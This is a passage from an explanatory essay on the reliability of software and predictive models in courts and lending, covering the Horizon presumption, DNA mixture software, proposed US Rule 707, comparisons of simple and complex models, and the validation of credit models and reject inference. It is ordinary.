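The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, "including Artificial Intelligence and algorithms", and gave accounting programs and automated fraud detection as examples. It proposed to leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of what is on a phone. Leaving out breathalyser readouts and phone reports is hard to defend. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, and a phone report depends on software that decodes the phone's files, so a coding error could make either one wrong.

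The government worried mainly about workload. Prosecutors use computer evidence in many driving cases, and ministers warned in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that having to prove every device works could slow cases down. They also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption would prevent. This is partly right, since the Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions largely because of such failures. But a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a program works has less reason to look for its faults.

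PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable. A few years earlier, Marshall, Mason, Christie and several computer scientists, including Ladkin, had made a more modest proposal. Anyone relying on a computer's output should first disclose a standard set of records, such as known bugs and changes to the software, and should have to prove reliability only if those records gave reason for doubt. This would deal with the access problem directly without requiring an expert in every speeding case.

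Baroness Chakrabarti instead proposed simply restoring section 69, in an amendment that appears in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. The ministry had noted that the old wording could now cover every email and social media post. In the February 2026 debate, a supporter of the amendment asked what had come of the call for evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the March debate, a peer complained that the law still treated computer evidence as reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses, and the presumption appears to remain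 in force.

### Software that interprets mixed DNA

Horizon kept accounts, and people inferred guilt from them. Software for interpreting DNA mixtures comes closer to assessing a suspect. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from three or four people, some of it damaged, and analysts often can't separate the profiles by eye. A program therefore calculates a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

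A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it isn't. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they may not be 1,000 to 1. The program calculates a ratio for each location on the genome that the laboratory tests, then multiplies the ratios together.

New York City's medical examiner's office wrote a DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases from 2011. Defence experts couldn't inspect the code until 2016, when a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to hand it over in a case about illegal guns. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that in some circumstances dropped a DNA location from the calculation.

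Suppose fourteen locations together give a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the fifteenth gives 0.2, which points away from the suspect. The correct combined ratio is 200. If the program drops the fifteenth location, it reports 1,000, and the jury hears evidence that looks five times stronger than it is.

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and colleagues measured how the function affected samples from the office's own validation study. It dropped data in 104 of the 439 samples, or 23.7%, and tended to make people whose DNA was absent look more like contributors. The original study hadn't revealed this because it tested the program before the office added the function. The office maintained that FST was sound. New York judges disagreed about whether to admit its results, and in 2020 the state's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted them without a hearing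 on whether scientists generally accepted the method.

By then the office had switched to STRmix, a program from New Zealand and Australia that has had coding faults of its own. In 2015 the Queensland authorities confirmed that one of these faults had affected results in 60 criminal cases. The developers called the effect minor. They have also argued that running a program on known samples and checking its calculations finds faults better than reading the source code does.

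Prosecutors made a similar argument in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case. They wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a commercial program whose maker said that validation studies had shown it to be reliable. The program has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take about eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code, under a protective order, before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. The court held that the defence needed a real chance to check whether the program carried out the science correctly, but it didn't find TrueAllele unreliable.

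The court was right that validation studies can't replace code review. They test a sample of cases on one version of a program, and can easily miss a fault that appears only in unusual DNA mixtures or after an update. But someone who read all 170,000 lines still wouldn't know how often the method wrongly implicates people. Measuring that requires testing the program on mixtures whose contributors are already known. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers reviewed such studies and found good evidence for the leading programs only on mixtures of up to three people, where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

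Correct programs can also disagree. In a New York murder case in 2016, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for trace DNA from under the victim's fingernail, while STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 against the defendant. The programs model mixtures differently, so this disagreement could result without a bug in either. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own work, and later acquitted the defendant. In a 2021 draft review of the method's foundations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that there is no single correct likelihood ratio for a sample. It also found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpret mixtures.

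### The proposed American rule

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in American federal courts to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. That rule may not cover a program's output when a party offers it without an expert, perhaps through an employee who merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standards to such output. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it is reliable, which is the opposite of the English presumption.

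The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft of the new rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the department thought Rule 702 already covered the matter and the new rule addressed a speculative problem. Others feared it would apply to routine evidence such as location data, or that only rich litigants could afford the experts. In May 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee produced a new draft but did not recommend adopting it.

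The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. According to the accompanying note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether opponents and independent evaluators can access it. Those questions cover much of what went wrong with FST. Caproni, who ordered the release of FST's code, sits on the committee.

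But the committee also narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to evidence produced by artificial intelligence, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that invited experts at an October 2026 meeting struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

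The narrower rule would probably not cover a program like Horizon, which only kept accounts. An American defendant facing such a program would have to rely mainly on an older rule about authenticity, which calls for evidence that a system "produces an accurate result" but sets a much lower standard of proof than Rule 707 would. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas has claimed that poor software has so far done far more damage than AI, and the Post Office cases support his claim, because no AI system is known to have caused wrongful convictions on that scale. Part of the reason must be that ordinary software has been in use for longer and in far more places, so the comparison doesn't show that a particular AI system is safer than a particular accounting program, but it does count against exempting ordinary software from scrutiny.

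## Does more sophisticated mathematics give better decisions?

Even if its code is sound, a lender still has to choose the formula that turns an applicant's details into a score. The formula could be a sum that a clerk can do on paper or a network with millions of weights. Elaborate formulas can represent patterns that simple ones miss. On the records that banks and hospitals keep in tables, they often do better, but the gain is usually small.

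### From a points score to a neural network

A points score gives each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. An applicant might get two points for each missed payment, one if her debts exceed a third of her income and one if she started her job less than a year ago. The lender might refuse anyone with four or more points.

Logistic regression also adds up weighted facts, but a learning program chooses the weights to fit past borrowers, and the formula turns the sum into a probability:

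p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the applicant's details and the b's are the weights. Suppose z = −3.2 + 0.6 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debts as a share of income). A woman with one missed payment and debts of 30% of her income has z = −2, so her estimated chance of default is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Each further missed payment multiplies her odds of default by e^0.6, about 1.8, whatever her debts are.

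Boosted trees do not have that last restriction. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment and, if so, whether her debts exceed a third of her income. A missed payment can therefore count for more when debts are high. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A random forest also uses many trees, but builds them separately and averages their outputs.

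A neural network passes the details through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function between layers, such as the "max" in the toy network that flagged scans. With enough units, it can approximate almost any smooth relationship. Logistic regression is a neural network without the middle layers.

### What the extra complexity buys

The statistician Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that much of the reported progress in these methods would disappear in practice. He took ten data sets at random and looked up the best published result for each. He then compared it with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that adds up weighted facts. His measure was the share of the possible improvement that the old method achieves:

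share = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error rate from putting everyone in the largest group, m_L is the old method's error rate and m_T is the best method's. On a diabetes data set these were 35.0%, 22.1% and 19.8%, so the old method achieved 85% of the possible improvement. That was the lowest share among the ten data sets, and seven were above 90%.

This measure can hide a large difference when errors are rare. On one data set, the old method achieved 91% of the improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Hand acknowledges this, but thinks small differences in error rates often disappear in practice because the population changes.

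His example is a British bank's two-year personal loans from the 1990s. He fitted a decision tree and a linear rule to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree's mistakes cost less at first, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn how its first 5,000 loans turned out, and by then it would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer. So it would have started using the tree just as the advantage was fading.

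Even the choice of weights may matter little. Suppose three measures of financial trouble each have a correlation of 0.6 with the others. Hand shows that any weighted average of them with no negative weights must have a correlation of at least 0.73 with their plain average. This helps explain why crude points scores often work well.

In his reply, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) agreed that people oversell new methods but said that this doesn't show a lack of important progress, since the easiest gains naturally come first. Stine, in another *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing, and he had a point, because the bank's loans are a single case. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances and disputed only their size in practical problems.

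Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) later ran a much larger test in lending. In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, they compared 41 methods on eight sets of real credit data. Combinations of many different models did best, and logistic regression, the industry standard, came 16th. But more complex methods were not reliably more accurate. Two of the most elaborate, which pick a new combination of models for every applicant, came 32nd and last.

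The gaps between simple and sophisticated methods were mostly modest. An early draft with seven data sets, listed online as Lessmann, Seow and colleagues (2023), reports each method's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On six data sets, logistic regression was within about 0.02 of a random forest. On the seventh, with 150,000 borrowers, logistic regression scored 0.69 and the random forest scored 0.86. A lender with data like that would lose a great deal by assuming that logistic regression is good enough.

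Lessmann and colleagues also estimated the cost of each method's errors, varying the assumed cost of a bad loan from two to fifty times that of a wrongful refusal. On average, a random forest's errors cost 5.7% less than those of logistic regression, a worthwhile saving for a bank that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions. But the researchers tested each method on a random half of the same data rather than on later customers, so they didn't test Hand's point about change over time.

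In medicine, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 282 comparisons, from 71 studies, between logistic regression and machine learning methods such as trees and neural networks. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. That average is uncertain: where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78.

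Researchers had often biased their results by using all their data, including the test cases, to choose variables or settings. Flexible methods can benefit more from this than simple ones, which may be why they looked better in the weaker studies. The review doesn't show that machine learning is useless in medicine, because the studies were typically small, with a median of 1,250 patients, and the review excluded images and other data with very large numbers of measurements.

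Narrower clinical comparisons mostly have similar results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. It reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine-learning models. The machine-learning results ranged much more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98.

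The newest competing methods are neural networks already trained to make predictions from tables. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial data sets. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it makes predictions within seconds, and on average it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for hours. It scored 0.939, against 0.752 for an untuned boosted-tree program. These scores are scaled so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make even a tiny difference in AUC look large.

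TabArena, a benchmark published the same year by Nick Erickson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on TabPFN, compared a wider range of methods on 51 data sets. Pretrained models did especially well on the smaller data sets, and boosted trees remained strong. Hand's claim therefore needs updating, because the best methods for tables have improved since 2006 and a lender or hospital has more reason to try them. But these results are averages over many subjects, so a particular bank can't tell from them how much it would gain over logistic regression on next year's applicants.

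### Images and text

Complex models have a clear advantage with images. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten digits. A linear method that worked directly on the pixels misread 12% of them, while their neural network misread about 1%. Friedman raised the example of a program that reads postcodes. Hand agreed that it was a good one, and added that the way people write digits probably changes little over time.

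The difference is in what the inputs mean. "Three missed payments" is already a useful summary of a person's history, because someone decided to record it that way. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and many pixels change if the digit is written slightly further to the left. A network can build edges from pixels and shapes from edges, but a model that gives each pixel a fixed number of points cannot. Recognising tumours on scans and faces on camera raises the same problem.

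General-purpose language models have extended this advantage to text. A hospital can use one to find out from a doctor's letter that a patient has stopped taking a drug, and then enter that fact in an ordinary logistic regression that calculates the patient's risk. If a lender instead asks a language model for an applicant's chance of default, the lender has to check the model's estimates against real repayments, as with any other score, because a fluent explanation doesn't make an estimate calibrated.

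### COMPAS and a formula with two facts

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts in several American states have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), doesn't publish the full formula. Critics and the company have argued about which defendants its errors harm, but a more basic question is whether it predicts reoffending better than a much simpler method.

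In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They asked 400 people recruited online to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 defendants from short descriptions with seven facts, such as age, sex, the charge and the number of earlier crimes. Participants were right 62% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

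Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression with only two facts, age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, and a more flexible method with all seven facts did no better.

News reports often said that COMPAS had done worse despite using 137 pieces of information. Equivant replied that most of those are used to plan a defendant's supervision and treatment, and that only six inputs go into the risk score. The study shows that a court could have matched a commercial product with two facts from the defendant's file. But if Equivant is right, COMPAS is itself a fairly simple formula, so the study doesn't show that sophisticated mathematics failed.

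The result about people depended more on the conditions of the experiment. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and, under similar conditions, again found that people and algorithms did about equally well. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, people did much worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also outperformed people when both had more facts about each defendant, and in three other data sets.

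Feedback probably helped because it taught participants how common reoffending was. If only one defendant in ten reoffends, someone who predicts that half will reoffend must make many mistakes. Judges rarely get such feedback, and never within seconds. A court that dropped its risk scores because lay people had matched them in 2018 would therefore be relying on a result obtained with immediate feedback, which its judges don't get.

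### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should use a black box (a model too complicated for people to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret) for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. She thinks one usually does when the data are meaningful facts in a table. Her example is a rule for the Broward County data that is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest if the defendant

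- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

Suppliers often offer a second, simpler program that explains the black box's outputs. Rudin objects that if the simpler program always matched the black box, the lender or court could use it instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some people, and nobody can tell from its explanations which ones. Readable models also make faulty data easier to spot. A defendant who knows that the rule counts earlier offences can point out that a clerk typed 7 instead of 1.

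One reply is that accuracy and readability sometimes conflict. Random forests had a small but consistent advantage in the credit benchmarks, and complex models have a large one on images. Rudin answers that analysts can often close the gap by improving the data used in a simple model, and her group has built image networks that explain a classification by showing similar parts of known images. She seems right about predicting reoffending, where even COMPAS is no more accurate than simple models. A lender can find out whether she is right about credit only by building a good readable model and comparing it with a complex one, which takes time and expertise.

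Another reply is that people may not use a readable model well. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had volunteers estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. This is a reason not to count on staff to catch errors case by case. The finding matters less to Rudin's argument about audits, since an auditor can spend days on the same three-line rule.

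### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers. Model A relies mostly on payment history and model B on how long people have stayed at the same address and in the same job. Each is right about 900 borrowers, but not the same 900:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Each model can only output "lend" or "decline", so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens for 120 people. The nurse who moved to be nearer her hospital and has never missed a payment might be one of them, with model A approving her and model B declining her. The models are equally accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either. If the bank has bought B, she gets no loan, though a bank using A would lend to her.

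Researchers call this model multiplicity. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured it in 2020 on the Broward County records. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. Among all the models within that 1% margin, the prediction for 44% of defendants depended on the choice of model.

Multiplicity helps Rudin's case in one way, because if many different models are about equally accurate, one of them is probably readable. A lender can also use multiplicity by fitting several good models and sending applicants whose predictions differ between models to a loan officer, so that the outcome doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

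The disagreement may not show up until a system is used in a new setting. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained the same network several times on photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The versions detected eye disease about equally well in new photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

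The group calls this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many possible models results. A hospital would have had to test its version on its own cameras to find out whether it was good.

### What no formula can supply

A better formula can't make up for information that the data don't contain. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to see how well anyone could predict what would happen to families. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about American children and their parents, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams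 had not seen.

The best entries were only slightly better than a regression with four variables. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that these scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others (6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had a parent who had been laid off). Salganik and colleagues also found that the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

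The study had only about 4,000 families, so a larger sample might have improved the predictions. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for other sources of error by interviewing 40 of the families. Some of what had shaped the children's lives was missing from the surveys, and some of it happened after the last survey the teams could use. A lender has the same problem when an applicant falls ill after applying.

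Nor can a formula correct a target that is wrong. Suppose the bank's records label 5% of defaulters as good borrowers and 5% of good borrowers as defaulters. Hand gives the formula for what a model will then learn. For an applicant whose true chance of default is p, the apparent chance is

p* = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

If p is 6%, p* is 10.4%. A lender with a threshold of 10% will refuse her, although it would lend to her if it knew the true figure was 6%. A more powerful method trained on the same records will only estimate the 10.4% more precisely.

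The cost of each kind of error also has to come from outside the mathematics. Hand reports that most published comparisons of methods treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose model C wrongly refuses 100 good borrowers and accepts 40 defaulters, while model D refuses 150 and accepts 30. C makes fewer errors, 140 against 180. But if a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a default costs 9, C's errors cost 460 and D's cost 420, so the bank should choose D. If the bank also counts the applicant's loss and raises the cost of a wrongful refusal to 3, the totals become 660 for C and 720 for D, so it should choose C.

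## When can a lender rely on a credit model?

Of the three sectors, lending offers the best conditions for checking a model. A large lender makes thousands of similar loans, learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, and can calculate what each mistake cost. Banks have also monitored credit scores for decades. But their repayment records cover only the people they lent to.

### What credit models predict

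Most credit models estimate the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within a fixed period, usually one to three years. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit files of 50 million Americans, defining default as 90 days behind within 24 months. They also tried looser definitions, and found that counting a single missed card payment as a default caught more of the people who defaulted on their mortgages, but also more who didn't. A longer period captures more defaults, but the lender has to wait longer before it can test the model, and even three years leaves out most of the life of a mortgage.

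Lenders usually fit a model to older loans and test it on newer ones. They check how well it ranks borrowers, often by its AUC, and whether it is calibrated. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, the lender should expect about 500 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number will rarely fall below 455 or above 545 by chance, so 600 defaults would mean the estimates were too low.

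In practice borrowers don't default independently, because a recession can put many of them out of work at once. So the 600 defaults might mean that the model is poor, or only that it was a bad year. Lenders therefore compare several years. They also track the mix of scores among new applicants, which they can do without waiting for anyone to default.

### What the record supports

Lenders have good reason to rely on scores to rank borrowers with long credit histories. In Blattner and Nelson's data, a widely used American score had an AUC of 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts.

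Models can also make better decisions than human underwriters. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams analysed an experiment in American car lending that divided about 140,000 applications at random between an algorithm and underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit each. Because the division was random, the underwriters can't have done worse just by getting harder cases.

Perhaps the best evidence that automation widens access comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which American lenders made government-backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Sabrina Howell and colleagues reported in 2024 that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from highly automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent to more Black-owned firms. Differences in how firms applied, or in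 their existing ties to banks, didn't fully explain this.

But these lenders bore no credit risk, so the study shows that taking people out of the process can help, not that credit models judge risk well. The evidence on ordinary mortgages is mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found in 2022 that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than equally risky white borrowers. The gap at online lenders was about the same as elsewhere for one large class of mortgages and sometimes smaller for another.

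A model's good record can also become out of date because lenders change how they work. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig showed this with American mortgages from before the 2008 crisis. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to check things that investors couldn't see in the data, such as a borrower's job security. New borrowers were therefore riskier than earlier ones with the same recorded details, and models fitted to the earlier loans underestimated how many would default.

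### The applicants a lender refused

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves 600 of them, and 30 of those borrowers default, so the observed default rate is 5%. Nobody knows whether the other 400 would have repaid. The default rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 3% (30 in 1,000), if all 400 would have repaid, to 43% (430 in 1,000), if all 400 would have defaulted.

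In general, if the bank approves a share a of applicants and a share d of those default, the overall rate r satisfies

a × d ≤ r ≤ a × d + (1 − a)

This range is as wide as the share of applicants the bank refused, 1 − a. More data of the same kind won't narrow it. A bank with a million applicants and the same approval rate would still have a range 40 percentage points wide.

For real lenders the range can be much wider. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, with 53,367 loans, 8,644 defaults and 337,277 refused applications. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted, but the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption or evidence from outside the loan book.

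A lender's own records are a much better basis for refusing more people than for accepting more. Suppose the bank wants to be stricter, and the 100 riskiest people it approved account for 12 of the 30 defaults. It can calculate from its records that without them it would have had 18 defaults among 500 borrowers, or 3.6%. If it instead wants to approve another 100 people, it could end up with anything from 30 to 130 defaults among 700 borrowers, or 4% to 19%.

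### Estimating what they would have done

Lenders call this problem reject inference. The simplest approach is to take a model fitted to approved borrowers and apply it to the people the bank refused. If the model's average predicted risk for the 400 is 20%, the bank would expect 80 of them to default, for a total of 110 defaults in 1,000, or 11%.

This assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to default. The assumption is reasonable if a formula made every decision from those details, but it fails if staff also used information that isn't in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of applicants with a court judgment against them, whom staff may turn down despite a good score. If the 400 would default at twice the estimated rate, the overall rate is 19% instead of 11%.

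The bank also needs to have approved at least some applicants of every kind. If it has always refused people with a risk above 10%, it has no borrowers above that level to learn from, and its estimate for them depends on how the formula extends beyond the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both assumptions to give a single answer. If the decision-maker had information outside the record, the paper's method can give only a range.

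Other methods need other assumptions:

| Method | What the lender does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants | People with the same recorded details are equally risky, whether approved or refused |
| Parcelling | Multiplies the estimated risk of refused applicants by a chosen factor | The factor is right |
| Heckman's selection model | Models approval and default together | Unrecorded influences on the two follow a particular statistical pattern |
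| Shadow variable | Uses a fact that predicts default but played no part in approval | Such a fact exists |
| Other loans | Checks whether refused applicants repaid other lenders | People who default on one kind of loan tend to default on others |

Shadow variables are hard to find in lending. A competent lender uses any recorded fact that predicts default, so such facts have usually influenced approval too. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case, and found no usable shadow variable in either. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when approval depended on unrecorded information, the choice of method depends on expert judgement that the lender can't test on its own data.

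A lender can get evidence about the applicants it would normally refuse by approving some of them at random. If the bank lends to 100 of the 400 people it would normally refuse, and 20 default, the default rate for all 400 is probably between about 12% and 28%. The rate for all 1,000 applicants is then between about 8% and 14%, a much narrower range than the 3% to 43% without this evidence. The bank will make some bad loans, which also hurt the people who can't repay them.

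Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of the people who received them, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it approved as usual. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked for Monedo, used the random loans to test nine ways of allowing for refused applicants when building a model. Only four did better overall than ignoring those applicants. The best, the researchers' own, raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.67.

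Refused applicants mattered more when the researchers measured how good a model was. Testing it only on approved borrowers gave an AUC that was typically wrong by about 0.12. The researchers then assigned outcomes to refused applicants at random, using probabilities from earlier scores, and averaged the results over many repetitions. This cut the error to about 0.01. It probably worked so well because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so staff weren't acting on unrecorded information. A bank whose officers often overrule the score can't count on an error this small.

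A lender that approves no applicants at random can easily fall into circular reasoning. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian firms, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk, and the study concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But none of the 264 had a loan to repay, so there were no repayment records to test the ratings against. The result shows that the model's ratings mostly match the earlier decisions, but both could be wrong about the same firms.

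### People with thin credit files

Even when people's outcomes are known, a credit score can be less informative for some than for others. Refused mortgage applicants have no mortgage to repay, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether these applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. The score's AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

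Much of this was due to thin files, which are credit records with few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

A noisy score can hurt a good borrower even if it isn't biased against her. A sensible lender combines what it knows about her with what it knows about similar applicants:

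estimate = w × (her own score) + (1 − w) × (average for similar applicants)

The weight w on an applicant's own record is higher when scores are more reliable. Suppose her record suggests a 4% risk, while similar applicants average 12%. If her file is long, w might be 0.9, and the estimate is 4.8%. If it is thin, w might be 0.2, and the estimate is 10.4%. A lender with a threshold of 10% would then refuse her the loan she could have used to build a longer record.

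Blattner and Nelson fitted their own models, including random forests and boosted trees, using 219 facts from each credit file. They also tried fitting a separate model for each group and giving the groups equal weight in training, but the gap in accuracy between groups hardly changed. Differences in the contents of the files explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no past default, perhaps because poorer and minority workers have less stable incomes. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. To make scores that precise, a lender would need better information about poorer and minority applicants.

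### Who gains from machine learning

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues asked who would benefit if American mortgage lenders switched from logistic regression to machine learning. They used data on more than nine million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind within three years. A random forest was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC about 0.01 higher.

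The random forest estimated a lower risk than logistic regression for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market, switching to the forest let slightly more people borrow but widened the gap in interest rates between groups. These differences arose mainly because the forest could fit more complicated patterns, not because it used other variables as proxies for race.

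The forest may have been right about the borrowers who lost. Suppose a simple model gives 200 people an 8% risk of default, and a better one correctly splits them into 100 people at 4% and 100 at 12%. A lender with a threshold of 10% would accept all 200 under the simple model but refuse the second hundred under the better one. If those hundred come mostly from one group, that group loses because the predictions became more accurate. But the forest was trained only on loans that lenders had made, so the study can't show how well it would predict default among applicants whom lenders had turned away.

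### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service couldn't explain why. Other customers, including a co-founder of Apple, made similar complaints, and New York's financial regulator investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applications. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

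The bank could explain its decision about every person who had complained to the regulator, using ordinary reasons such as income, debts and missed payments. But the applicants hadn't received these explanations. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not credit limits. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal at first. After the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised the limits of the two women in the best-known cases to match their husbands'. Apple's website later listed the kinds of data used in the decisions.

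The inquiry tested whether the bank treated comparable men and women alike, not whether the credit limits matched people's ability to repay. A lender could therefore pass such an inquiry with a model that predicts badly for both sexes. The regulator also acknowledged that comparing people with the same credit characteristics doesn't account for past discrimination that may have shaped those characteristics.

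### Alternative data and language models

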